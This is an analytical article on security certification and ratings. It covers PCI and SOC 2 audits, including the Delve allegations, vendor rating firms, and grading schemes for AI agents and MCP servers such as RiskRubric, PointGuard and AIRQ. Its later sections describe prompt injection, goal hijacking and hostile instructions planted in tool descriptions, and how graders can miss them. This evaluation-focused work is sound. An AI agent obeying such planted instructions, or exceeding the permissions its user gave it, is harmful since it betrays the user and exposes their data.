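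When Trustwave passed Target in September, it may have missed faults within the scope of its assessment. Some of the faults may have been outside that scope, or may have appeared in the weeks that followed. The public record doesn't show which of these happened. In its annual report, Target said that an independent assessor had found "that portion of our network" compliant, and that it expected the card networks' investigator to disagree (Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* (2014)). Target and the card networks both had money at stake, because Target's liability depended partly on whether it had been compliant.

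Mulligan (2014) told senators in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that Target had met about 300 separate requirements, and added, "Yet the reality is that our systems were breached." Other retailers and payment processors had also reported breaches within a year of being certified, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. These cases can't show whether certified businesses are breached less often than others. That comparison would also require the number of certified businesses that had no breach, and a similar count for businesses that were never certified.

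### Delve: what is alleged and what is known

TRUSTe skipped reviews and Trustwave may have missed problems, but in Delve's case much of the checking allegedly never took place. Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates quickly. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements, and that the auditors signed whatever they received.

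The allegations against Delve are based on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, says that an analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports and that the drafts already contained conclusions. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the allegations as fact, says that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

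Delve disputed the claims and said the reports resembled each other because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. This is a reasonable answer to part of the charge, because honest reports on two similar start-ups could share many pages, and even a typo if it was in the template. But a template would not explain a test result that someone wrote before the test. Similar wording alone therefore can't show whether an auditor examined each company, which is the important question.

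Several customers announced they were moving to Delve's rivals, and the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company. These reactions show that people took the allegations seriously, not that the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), published at the end of March, qualified them with "if accurate", and the accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified them independently. None of these accounts reports that a court or regulator found fraud. WeMoral mentions a class action, but the claims in a lawsuit are also allegations.

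Companies that bought from Delve's customers on the strength of these reports were trusting the auditor, and probably knew nothing about how the auditor worked. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal exposure. Some of Delve's customers may have had good security, but the reports are now little evidence of it.

### The case for certification

A certificate can do some good even when it is weak evidence of security. PCI DSS, for example, sets minimum security requirements. Without them, a small shop might never have thought about who can access its card data, and a bank would have no agreed list of what to ask for. But the minimum has to be high enough to exclude someone. According to one account that Edelman cites, TRUSTe's first rules required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said.

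Certification also creates promises that others can enforce. The FTC could act against TRUSTe because TRUSTe had said publicly that it reviewed companies every year. After the Target breach, two banks sued both the retailer and Trustwave. They dropped the case soon afterwards without giving a reason (Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*), and Trustwave denied that it had monitored Target's network. So certifiers face some liability, but not much. TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its certificates. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence, which would give them a reason to turn away bad applicants.

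The paperwork may be the most useful part of an assessment. To prepare for one, a company has to write down which systems it has, who can use them and who is responsible for each control. The records also let others check the assessor later. The FTC's order required TRUSTe to keep detailed records of its children's privacy assessments for ten years, and people were able to compare Delve's reports after they leaked.

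### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification of this kind for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor reviews an applicant's policies and safeguards, and testers attack its agent, including with prompt injection. The certificate lasts a year, with further technical tests every quarter.

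Checking the agent as well as the paperwork is a clear advantage over a scheme that relies on a company's own description. Quarterly tests also leave less time for a certificate to become outdated, although a developer can replace the model behind an agent in a day. The link to insurance could also help, because an insurer that pays out when a certified agent causes a loss has a reason to be strict, which TRUSTe lacked. How strong that reason is depends on which losses the policy covers.

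The certificate shows the public only that an agent has passed. Like a SOC 2 logo, it doesn't give attack success rates, and it doesn't list which channels the testers used or how many times they tried each attack. To find out, a buyer has to ask the company for the test report, and also check that the version tested is the one on sale.

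## Security ratings of vendors from outside scans

Security rating firms scan the internet-facing parts of companies' networks, usually without asking, and sell the results to customers, insurers and investors. A company can decline to pay for a SOC 2 report, but it can't stop these scans. Communications of the ACM compares the firms to credit rating agencies. Two of the best-known security rating firms are Bitsight, which scores companies from 250 to 900, and SecurityScorecard, which gives grades from A to F and covers more than 12 million organisations.

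EU law has added to the demand for these ratings. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, point out that the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to monitor the technology risk from their suppliers continuously. A scanner that can run every day suits that requirement better than an auditor's yearly visit.

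### From internet addresses to a grade

The rater first works out which internet addresses and domain names belong to the company. It then looks for signs of trouble at those addresses, weights each sign, and turns the total into a number or a letter.

The first step, matching internet addresses to organisations, is hard because no single directory lists who uses which address. Regional registries record who holds large blocks, but their records often name only the internet provider, and nobody forces the holders to keep them up to date. Many companies also rent servers from cloud providers, which keep moving addresses between customers. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, call the matching labour-intensive and error-prone, and say it leaves out millions of smaller organisations.

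In a 2015 study, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues included the city of Mansfield, Ohio, whose website had been defaced. The site's address belonged to Linode, a hosting company. The researchers couldn't separate the city from Linode's other customers, so they used Linode's whole network to represent it. A rater that did the same would be grading the city on other customers' servers. A rater can also miss addresses that a large company has registered under another name, and if the company's worst server is among them, the grade will be too high.

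A scanner can easily check each of a company's internet addresses, list the open ports (the numbered points where a computer accepts connections), and often read the version of the software running there. If that version has a known flaw, the company hasn't patched it. Other signs of trouble are indirect. SecurityScorecard runs servers called sinkholes that receive some of the traffic infected computers try to send to whoever controls them. It also looks for leaked company data and signs that employees use outdated browsers.

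Raters don't test every company on the same things. A company that hasn't installed a mail security feature, for example, can't be marked on how well it has set that feature up. Hanad and colleagues studied 5,188 records from a commercial rating platform and found that companies with lower scores tended to have fewer applicable checks. Two companies with the same score may therefore have passed and failed different tests.

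Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, explains how SecurityScorecard combines its more than 200 kinds of measurement. For each kind, it compares the company's number of faults with the average for companies that have a similar number of internet addresses. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, *z*, and adds up the results:

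total = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Each weight *w* depends on how closely that kind of fault has correlated with past breaches. SecurityScorecard then rescales the total to a score from 0 to 100. Suppose companies of a certain size expose four remote-login services on average, with a standard deviation of two. A company that exposes eight is two standard deviations worse than its peers. If its peers then close some of theirs, its score can fall even though it has changed nothing. If another organization's servers are wrongly attributed to the company, they add faults and also change which peers it is compared with.

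Rating firms keep their exact formulas secret, so outsiders can't recalculate their ratings as they can an SSL Labs grade. The firms also disagree with one another. Hanad and colleagues cite a comparison in which several platforms gave substantially different assessments of the same organisations. CyberCompare, which helps companies buy security products, had several rating firms scan one test domain and got significantly different findings.

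### What a scan from outside can't see

Security ratings are based on public data that leaves out much of a company's internal security, as *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) acknowledges. At Target, an internet scan could not have detected the open path from a contractor's login to the cash registers or the alarms that staff ignored.

It also wouldn't have shown that the contractor had lost its password. Supplier breaches are common. Mishra's *Managing Cyber Risk* cites figures from ISS-Corporate, which sells cyber risk scores, showing that a third of almost 700 incidents at large and mid-sized US companies in two years involved a supplier or other third party. Claims Journal (2025) describes a SecurityScorecard sample of insurance companies in which 77% had an A or a B, but 59% of the breaches involved third parties. An insurer's own grade therefore covers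 only part of its risk, though the sample doesn't show how many of the breached companies had good grades. A customer would need to know who the suppliers were to look up their grades too.

### Do the ratings predict breaches?

Liu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could forecast an organisation's security incidents. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five described badly configured systems, such as web certificates that browsers don't trust. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the organisation's addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning. A further 72 summarised how those counts rose and fell, and the last was the organisation's size.

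The researchers matched these measurements to more than 1,000 incident reports from three public collections, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those with no known incident. The configuration faults, the measurements most like an SSL Labs test, were the weakest predictors when used alone. The best predictors were summaries of how the blacklist counts changed, which partly reflect how quickly an organisation cleans up infected machines.

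A false alarm rate of 10% is high when few organisations have incidents. Known victims made up well under 1% of the organisations in the study. Suppose the true figure were 1%. Out of 10,000 organisations, the program would flag 90 of the 100 victims and 990 of the 9,900 others, so only one in twelve flagged organisations would be a victim.

The study also applied the program to five of the biggest breaches of 2014, with an example cut-off of 0.85. It flagged four and missed Target, which scored 0.84. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85, so a slightly higher cut-off would have missed it too. The score plotted for JP Morgan Chase is for Online Tech, a hosting company the bank used. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security funded the work, and two of the authors also belonged to QuadMetrics, a security analytics company.

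Liu and colleagues built their own predictor, so their result doesn't validate any commercial rating. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested Bitsight's ratings using its clients' insurance reports. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October 2022) covers about 12,000 organisations, of which 2.35% had an incident in an average year. Companies rated 650 to 700 were 1.5 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. The figure was 3.2 times for companies rated 500 to 650 and 4.8 times for those below 500. This is a fair test of prediction because the broker used each company's rating from the start of the year, before the incidents happened.

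But the overall rating was only the fifth-best signal in the study. A company's patching speed was a better indicator of its risk than its Bitsight rating, because the rating formula gave too little weight to patching and some other strong signals. Bitsight planned to change the weights.

Marsh McLennan did a similar study with SecurityScorecard. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* lists seven component scores that predicted incidents, with the security of employees' computers ranked first. The total score isn't on the list, although it was the best predictor in one industry group of 172 companies. The study also found that 1.6% of companies with revenue under $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those with more than $1 billion. This sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's best and worst rating bands. The Bitsight study describes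 no adjustment for size, so some of the risk it links to low ratings may be due to company size.

Neither paper says who paid for it. Bitsight (2022) called the first an "independent study", and Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data. However, the two companies were already business partners and had agreed to do joint research, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*. Five SecurityScorecard employees were on the project team for the second paper.

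The raters' own figures are larger. Bitsight checked the ratings of 27,458 companies against 2,671 breaches and found that companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a breach as those rated 700 or higher. SecurityScorecard used to advertise that companies it graded F were 7.7 times as likely to have a breach as those it graded A, a figure that also appeared in a Business Wire announcement of an insurance offer. It now puts the ratio at 13.8. Sohval attributes the increase to new weights, which SecurityScorecard chose to match past breaches as closely as possible.

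The 13.8 may not hold for future breaches, for two reasons. Sohval does not describe testing the weights on a separate set of breaches, so they may fit past breaches better than future ones. Also, a breached company's score is an average that runs until four weeks after the estimated date of the breach, so it may include traces of the intrusion itself, such as traffic from infected machines. In the study's favour, when choosing the weights, Sohval compared breached companies with others that had a similar number of internet addresses.

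The studies disagree about which signs matter. Sohval found that weak TLS settings, which SSL Labs grades, had the closest link to breaches. Marsh McLennan found only a modest link between TLS settings and its clients' incidents. Liu and colleagues found that untrusted certificates mattered most among the configuration faults they measured, possibly because so many of the incidents they studied were attacks on websites. A rater that tunes its weights to one kind of incident may do worse on another.

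Sarabi and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a newer study that predicted incidents from the software visible on organisations' websites. At a false alarm rate of 10%, their program caught 78% of the victims in a general collection of incidents but only 60.5% of ransomware victims, and it did worse when they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. *Risky Business* (2019), by Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, one of whom worked at Bitsight, used the company's data on nearly 37,000 organisations and found that visible faults were associated with more botnet infections (hijacked computers under an attacker's control). Scanners can also detect those infections from outside, so the result provides little evidence about breaches. In July 2026, Hanad and colleagues still described the validity of commercial ratings as debated.

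In several data sets, poorly rated companies have more incidents. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the firms that sell the ratings took part in the main tests of them.

### What an F means when breaches are rare

Suppose a bank has 10,000 suppliers. The number of suppliers with each grade and the risks for grades A to D are invented, but the risk for an F uses SecurityScorecard's full ratio of 13.8.

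| Grade | Suppliers | Risk of a breach in a year | Breached | Not breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 5,940 |
| B to D | 3,500 | 2% | 70 | 3,430 |
| F | 500 | 13.8% | 69 | 431 |

In a given year, 86% of the F-rated suppliers have no breach, even though an F multiplies the risk almost fourteenfold. A-rated suppliers have 60 of the 199 breaches, or 30%, because so many suppliers have an A. If an F multiplied the risk by only 4.8, the ratio for Bitsight's lowest band in the Marsh McLennan study, 95% of the F-rated suppliers would have no breach, and A-rated suppliers would have 39% of all breaches.

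The grades would still be useful to the bank. The F-rated suppliers are 5% of the total but have 35% of the breaches, so the bank should question them first. But if it dropped all of them, it would lose 431 suppliers that weren't going to have a breach that year. If it questioned only them, it would miss almost two-thirds of the breaches.

### Equifax before its breach

In 2017, intruders stole data on 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to patch a web server. They got in around mid-May and ran more than 9,000 queries over 76 days, according to a House committee report that Krebs on Security (2018) summarises.

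TechBeacon's *Equifax hack story gets worse worse worse* quotes a writer who had seen what appeared to be a Bitsight report on Equifax dated 8 September 2017, just after Equifax disclosed the breach. The report gave Equifax an F for application security, in the bottom 10% of all companies, and a D for patching, in the bottom 30%. The article doesn't give the overall rating, so customers who checked only that rating may have seen a better or worse result.

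Both low grades were in areas relevant to the breach. But the report says Equifax had held the F for the past 60 days, or since 10 July, about eight weeks after the intruders got in. The patching grade is better evidence of a warning because it had been falling steadily for a year. A customer could not have learned from either grade which server was exposed or that Equifax would take months to notice an intruder. A later Senate report blamed the lack of a coherent patching policy, a sprawling network and poor communication between departments (ITPro's *The Equifax Effect*), and much of that is invisible from outside.

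An earlier warning came from MSCI, a company that rates investments. In August 2016, it cut Equifax to CCC, its lowest rating for environmental, social and governance risks, and gave it zero out of ten for privacy and data security. MSCI had found no evidence of regular security audits or a plan for handling a breach, and it cited an earlier leak of tax and salary data on 431,000 people (Insurance Business' *Why the Equifax hack was not a surprise*). Equifax's rivals TransUnion and Experian scored 4.9 and 6.9, according to Consumerist's *Equifax Security Failings Were Flagged By Wall Street Firm* (2017). MSCI judged policies and past conduct, which a scan doesn't cover. The Equifax breach alone doesn't show that a zero predicts breaches, because other companies with that score may have had none.

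Equifax's *How We're Measured*, which gives results for 2020, says that a ratings company placed Equifax in the top 3% of the 1,000 largest US firms for security.

### The 2017 principles and how disputes work

In June 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce published six *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*, backed by rating firms and large companies.

- **Transparency:** raters should explain their methods and sources well enough for rated companies to understand their ratings.
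- **Dispute, correction and appeal:** a rated company may challenge its rating and supply corrections, and the rater should mark the rating as disputed until they settle the matter.
- **Accuracy and validation:** raters should base ratings on data or label them as opinion, and show how well their models have performed.
- **Model governance:** raters should give notice before they change their methods and explain how existing ratings may move.
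- **Independence:** buying the rater's services should not affect a rating, and companies that aren't customers may also see and challenge theirs.
- **Confidentiality:** raters should protect what companies tell them during a dispute and should not publicise individual ratings.

The principles are voluntary, and the last one helps to explain why Equifax's overall rating never became public. SecurityScorecard lets every organisation see its own rating, but Hanad and colleagues say the industry still keeps its formulas secret. They wanted to let companies find out how much a repair would raise their score, but had to use an approximate model because exact answers could reveal the formula.

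Disputes today are mostly about facts. The company tells the rater that an address belongs to someone else, or that it has fixed a fault, and the rater checks and updates the record. The company can't check whether the rater gave the fault the right weight, and the rater decides disputes about its own work. Disputes also correct only the errors that lower a company's rating, because a company has no reason to report its worst server if the rater has overlooked it.

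## Letter grades for AI agents and their tool servers

Several organisations now grade AI agents, the models inside them and the MCP servers that supply their tools. These grades are meant to show what an internet scan can't, such as what a company's agent does when it reads a hostile email.

The schemes work in different ways. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, attacks AI systems and scores the results. The security company PointGuard AI inspects the code and upkeep of MCP servers. Adversa AI, another security company, hosts the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which rates agents on how their makers built and protected them. A poor result may therefore mean that an attack worked, that a program uses an outdated library, or that a vendor has published little about its defences.

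### RiskRubric's grades for models

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association for the security industry, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to help companies choose a language model. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes how the first version worked. A single program, which CSA calls a scanner, attacked each model automatically and collected public information about it. RiskRubric scored the model on six qualities, called pillars, and combined the scores into a number from 0 to 100 and a letter from A to F.

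The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025) told security managers that they could use the grades to choose models "without running your own time-consuming and costly tests". The report cards were available to download immediately, but CSA promised to release the detailed test logs only in the coming months. Managers who approved a model before the logs were released could not check its grade against them.

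These grades also covered models rather than agents. A test of how a model answers typed prompts doesn't show how it will treat an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and it doesn't cover the permissions and safeguards a developer adds around the model. Catteddu, CSA's chief technology officer, accepts that testing only the model misses much of what attackers can target.

### New weights in 2026

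In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced a second version of RiskRubric. Its *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) extends the scheme to MCP servers and agents. Scanners will assess agents on whole tasks, and the results will be much closer to what a buyer needs to know than a model's replies to prompts. The scheme's weights have also changed.

| Pillars | Weight in the first version | Weight in the second version |
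|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability and privacy | 20% each | 16% each |
| Transparency and safety | 15% each | 16% each |
| Excessive Agency | not included | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | dropped |

Catteddu says Reputation mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour, so dropping it makes the grade easier to interpret. Its replacement, Excessive Agency, covers whether a system stays within the task and permissions it was given. This is sensible to measure in an agent because a successful prompt injection often makes the agent do something its user never asked for.

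But the new weights can also raise a grade when the system hasn't improved. Suppose a system scores 70 for security and 95 on every other pillar, and the total is a simple weighted average. Under the old weights its total is

0.25 · 70 + 0.75 · 95 = 88.75

and under the new ones it is

0.20 · 70 + 0.80 · 95 = 90

If an A starts at 90, the system goes from a B to an A. A weakness that also caused the agent to exceed its permissions would lower the Excessive Agency score, and the two pillars together carry 36% of the weight. If both scored 70, the new total would be 86. The change helps a system whose security flaws don't show up as excessive agency, such as one that leaks a password in an ordinary reply. CSA also plans to adjust the weights for each type of system, so the final weights for agents may differ.

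The new scores depend on an attack's likely impact, likelihood and success rate, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026). Including impact addresses a problem with CAISI's average, which gave a harmless email the same weight as a malicious program. Likelihood is harder to estimate because few prompt injection incidents are on record. An estimate based mostly on expert opinion could affect a grade as much as a measured success rate.

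### Three scanners with the same blind spot

The second version will have several scanners instead of one. The first three come from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk, a company that sells AI risk scores. CSA will control the method. Each scanner's operator must keep the raw test results for others to audit, state which version of the method it used, and disclose when it is scoring its own products or an affiliate's. Its scores must also stay reasonably stable when it repeats a test.

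Each score will come with a confidence index based on how many different scanners contributed to it. Catteddu argues that no single evaluator can foresee every attack. That is a good reason to use several, and a second scanner can also expose the first one's mistakes. But counting the organisations that scanned a system doesn't show which channels they attacked.

Suppose three scanners test an agent with hostile web pages and emails but not with hostile tool descriptions, and the agent resists every attack. The agent gets a high score, with high confidence because three scanners tested it, even if it would obey almost any instruction in a tool description. A single scanner that tested all three channels would have found the problem, but its score would come with less confidence.

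A little arithmetic shows how far extra scanners can help. Suppose that 20% of an agent's weaknesses are in places that none of the scanners examines. Each scanner independently misses 30% of the weaknesses in the places it does examine. The chance that all *k* scanners miss a given weakness is then

0.2 + 0.8 · 0.3^*k*

The chance is 44% with one scanner and 22% with three, but it never falls below 20%, however many scanners CSA adds. In practice the scanners would also miss some of the same flaws in the places they do examine, because they follow the same method and may use the same published attacks. One trick, for example, fooled all eight scanners behind the website seals.

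More scanners would improve coverage if CSA gave them different channels to attack. But the index would rise just as much if a new scanner repeated the tests of the other two, so a buyer couldn't tell from the index alone whether coverage had improved.

How RiskRubric combines the scores also matters, because averaging can largely hide a problem that only one scanner found. If two scanners give an agent 95 and a third gives it 50 because it found a channel the others missed, the average is 80.

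The rule about stable scores could also discourage operators from testing with adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker may take a different route on every run and succeed on only some of them, while a fixed attack suite gives similar results each time. CSA allows variation "within reasonable bounds", so the strength of this effect depends largely on how wide it sets those bounds.

### Who wrote the rules, and whether the platform has launched

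The companies that run the scanners also helped write the method. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the concept paper and helped develop the scoring. Tumeryk now sells assessments based on it. PointGuard AI worked on the parts about MCP servers. Both companies know the subject well, which is presumably why CSA asked them, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer measures their own products can already produce.

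CSA's disclosure rule applies when an operator grades its own products, but not when it grades the product of a customer or of a company it hopes to sell to. CSA is a non-profit, but it sells training, and the corporate members of its AI foundation include Qualys, the company behind SSL Labs.

It isn't clear whether the new platform has opened. *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), promised it for later in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. CSA scheduled a webinar for 20 August on how Tumeryk automates assessments under the new version, so at least one partner had something to demonstrate. But the CSAI Foundation, the CSA offshoot that now manages RiskRubric, lists research from as late as November on its page and doesn't mention a launch. CSA may have opened the platform without announcing it, or missed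 its date.

CSA's June announcements also differ about what the platform will cover. The press release says it will add MCP servers, while Catteddu's post from the same day says MCP servers and agents. A buyer told that an agent has a RiskRubric grade should therefore check whether the grade covers the agent or only the model inside it.

### How adding up points can hide a failure

An invented scheme, not RiskRubric's, illustrates a problem that can arise when a grader turns attacks on an agent into points. Its tests fall into ten weighted categories, and a tester gives the agent 0 to 3 points on each test. A total of 90 or more is an A, and a total in the sixties is a C. Any grader that adds up points this way has the same problem.

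An agent gets 3 points for refusing an attack and logging it, 2 for refusing without logging, 1 for partial compliance, and 0 for full compliance. The grader averages the points in each category, divides by 3, and multiplies by the category's weight. The sum of the ten results is a score out of 100.

One category covers goal hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue a different goal from the one its user set. It has twelve tests and 15% of the weight. Suppose an agent scores 3 on nine of them and 1 on the other three. Its average is

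(9 · 3 + 3 · 1) / 12 = 2.5

so it earns 12.5 of the 15 points available. With full marks in the other nine categories, its total is 97.5, an A. Yet the agent went part of the way towards an attacker's goal in a quarter of the hijacking tests.

| Agent | Goal-hijack tests | Other categories | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly complies with three hijacks | nine 3s, three 1s | all 3s | 97.5 | A |
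| Fully complies with two hijacks | ten 3s, two 0s | all 3s | 97.5 | A |
| Refuses every attack but logs none | twelve 2s | all 2s | 67 | C |

The second agent in the table lets an attacker succeed completely twice, but its average is also 2.5, so it gets the same total as the first. A buyer who saw only the total of 97.5 couldn't tell the two agents apart. An agent that let one attack succeed completely and logged the other eleven would score 98.75, higher than either.

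Of the three agents, only the one graded C resisted every attack. In the goal-hijack tests, 17% of attacks on the second agent succeeded. The C-graded agent loses a third of the available points because it doesn't log the attacks. It is the best choice for someone whose main worry is that a hijacked agent will send out private files.

Logging deserves some credit, because an owner who sees a failed attack in a log may be able to block later attempts. But the scheme combines logging and resistance on a single scale. An agent gains one point for moving from partial compliance to refusal, and also one point for moving from refusal alone to refusal with a log entry. Few owners would value those improvements equally. If the grader reported resistance and logging separately, owners could decide how much each one mattered.

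Minimum scores for each category would improve the scheme. The ten categories have an average weight of 10%, so without minimums, an agent could score zero in a category of that weight, get full marks in the rest, and finish with 90. An agent that scored zero only in goal hijacking would still finish with 85. If an A also required an average of at least 2 points in every category, strong results elsewhere could not make up for such a failure. This would be stricter than SSL Labs' rule about zeros because it would also catch low scores above zero.

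Minimums limit how much a strong category can offset a weak one, but good results can still offset bad ones within a category. The first two agents in the table would still get an A, because nine or ten good results outweigh the bad ones. Suppose the agent with three partial failures had them on the only three tests that used tool descriptions. It would have partly failed every test of that channel, and its category average would still be 2.5 out of 3. The minimums would need to apply to channels as well as categories to catch this.

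Twelve tests are also too few to rule out a serious weakness. An agent that is vulnerable to 22% of such attacks would still resist all twelve about one time in twenty.

### PointGuard's grades for 36,527 MCP servers

RiskRubric's new version is meant to grade MCP servers as well as agents. One of its partners, PointGuard AI, has already graded 36,527 servers on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Its report, *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use*, gave 67% of them a D or an F and fewer than 15% an A or a B. The company discloses the weights and main inputs behind the grades.

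| Part of the grade | Weight | What PointGuard examines |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 50% | Flaws in the server's code and in the libraries it uses; passwords or keys left in the code; whether the project has a security policy |
| Operations | 30% | Who the publisher is and where they are based; the licence; how quickly the project resolves reported problems; peer review |
| Adoption | 20% | Downloads, likes, stars and forks (copies that other programmers have made) |

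For the security part, automated tools scan the code for risky patterns and compare its libraries with lists of known flaws. PointGuard then ranks the flaws by severity, how likely attackers are to exploit them, and whether anyone has already done so. These checks are useful because a company about to install an MCP server would want to know if it contains a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and few companies could inspect thousands of servers by hand.

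PointGuard also describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a server's tool descriptions, and says that a D or an F is a "direct signal that a server carries exactly this kind of exposure". But none of the inputs it lists for its grades involves checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

The code scanner might read some tool descriptions, since programmers often write them in the same files as the code. But this type of scanner looks for programming mistakes. An instruction planted in a description is ordinary English where English is expected, and the code around it can contain no mistakes.

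A server with a poisoned description could therefore get an A if its code were clean, its publisher verified and its project popular. An attacker who took over a well-run project would have all three from the start. PointGuard warns that a server's grade can get worse when "a tool description quietly changes", but according to its own list of inputs, such a change wouldn't affect the grade.

A harmless server can also get a low grade. Suppose each part of the grade has a score out of 100, and a programmer has just published a small server with no known flaws. It scores 100 for security, but only 40 for operations because the project has little history, and nothing for adoption because nobody has found it yet. Its total is

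0.5 · 100 + 0.3 · 40 + 0.2 · 0 = 62

On a common school scale, where a D covers the sixties, this server gets a D. An identical copy of its code from a famous publisher could get an A. Catteddu said CSA dropped Reputation from RiskRubric because using it confused the vendor's history with the behaviour of the thing being graded. Half of PointGuard's grade is open to much the same objection.

PointGuard's view has some merit. A neglected project with a leaked password is easier to take over, and whoever takes it over can rewrite its tool descriptions. Low grades might therefore correlate somewhat with poisoned descriptions. But a malicious publisher doesn't need to take over a project, because they write the descriptions themselves.

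PointGuard could test its claim by reading the tool descriptions of some servers at each grade and counting how many contain planted instructions. A D or an F is a signal only if planted instructions are more common among servers with those grades than among the rest. The company reports no such comparison.

Low grades are so common that they wouldn't be very informative even if they were strongly linked to poisoned descriptions. Suppose 1% of the servers, or about 365, have poisoned descriptions, and every one of them got a D or an F. About 24,500 servers have those grades, so a buyer who learned that a server had a D or an F would raise their estimate of the chance that it was poisoned from 1% to only 1.5%. A higher grade would be more useful in this example because it would rule out poisoning, but PointGuard's inputs give no reason to expect that its higher grades actually do so.

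Although 67% of the servers were graded D or F, the share of agents' connections that go to those servers could be much lower. A few popular servers probably handle much of the traffic, while thousands of others may be experiments that no company has ever installed. Popularity also raises a server's grade. PointGuard says the odds are overwhelming that agents using public servers are connecting to code their owners wouldn't knowingly allow, which would follow if agents chose servers at random from GitHub. Finding the actual share of connections would require weighting each server by its use.

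Other graders do try to assess how a server describes itself to an agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026), the start-up Manifold Security combines a score for the publisher's background with one for risks in the server's "declared surface", which would normally include its tool descriptions. The new RiskRubric indicators for MCP servers, which PointGuard helped to write, include "tool description fidelity". The name suggests a check that a description matches what the tool does. Such a check might catch a false description, but it could miss a hostile sentence added to the end of an accurate one.

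PointGuard sells a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers and can block servers with low scores, and its report on the grades ends by recommending the gateway. Low grades for public servers give companies more reason to buy it. The grades could still be accurate, and anyone can inspect the same code on GitHub. But the report leaves out how many points each item is worth, so an outsider can't use it to recalculate a server's grade.

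### AIRQ: exposure, damage and defences

AIRQ gives each agent a single score and places it in one of four groups, rather than giving it a letter grade. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) applied it to 100 agents of ten types, including coding assistants, browser agents and customer service agents.

Each agent gets three separate ratings. The attack surface rating covers how easily someone could compromise the agent, based on ten weighted routes of attack and an adjustment for published flaws. The blast radius rating covers how much damage a compromised agent could do, based on six factors. The defence controls rating has five components, such as whether the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach.

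The method keeps possible damage separate from ease of attack, which is an advantage over a plain attack success rate. Its weights and formulas are also public, whereas most security rating firms don't publish theirs.

The four groups depend on attack surface and defence controls alone.

| Group | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | High | Weak | 40% |
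| Tight Operators | Low | Strong | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Low | Weak | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | High | Strong | 11% |

The 11% figure drew the most attention. It is the share of agents that are both powerful and well defended, but Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* presented it as a pass rate. Another 33% have strong defences and less exposure, and Neelou and colleagues describe these Tight Operators as the lowest-risk group. In total, 44% of agents have strong defences, but anyone who read only the headline might think that 89% had failed a security test.

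Buyers could also misread the single score, because the highest-scoring agent isn't necessarily the one least likely to cause harm. Adversa AI describes the score as a measure of how much "AI Risk Appetite" an agent supports. It rises when an agent has more capability and the defences to match, and falls when an agent has little capability, even if its defences are adequate. A narrow agent from the lowest-risk group can therefore score below a more powerful one that carries more risk. The report acknowledges that an Exposed Giant can also score high.

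### Defences without public evidence

Public evidence supported only 17% of the credits that AIRQ gave for defences. Neelou and colleagues add that isolation, one of the most useful defences for limiting damage, was among the hardest to verify.

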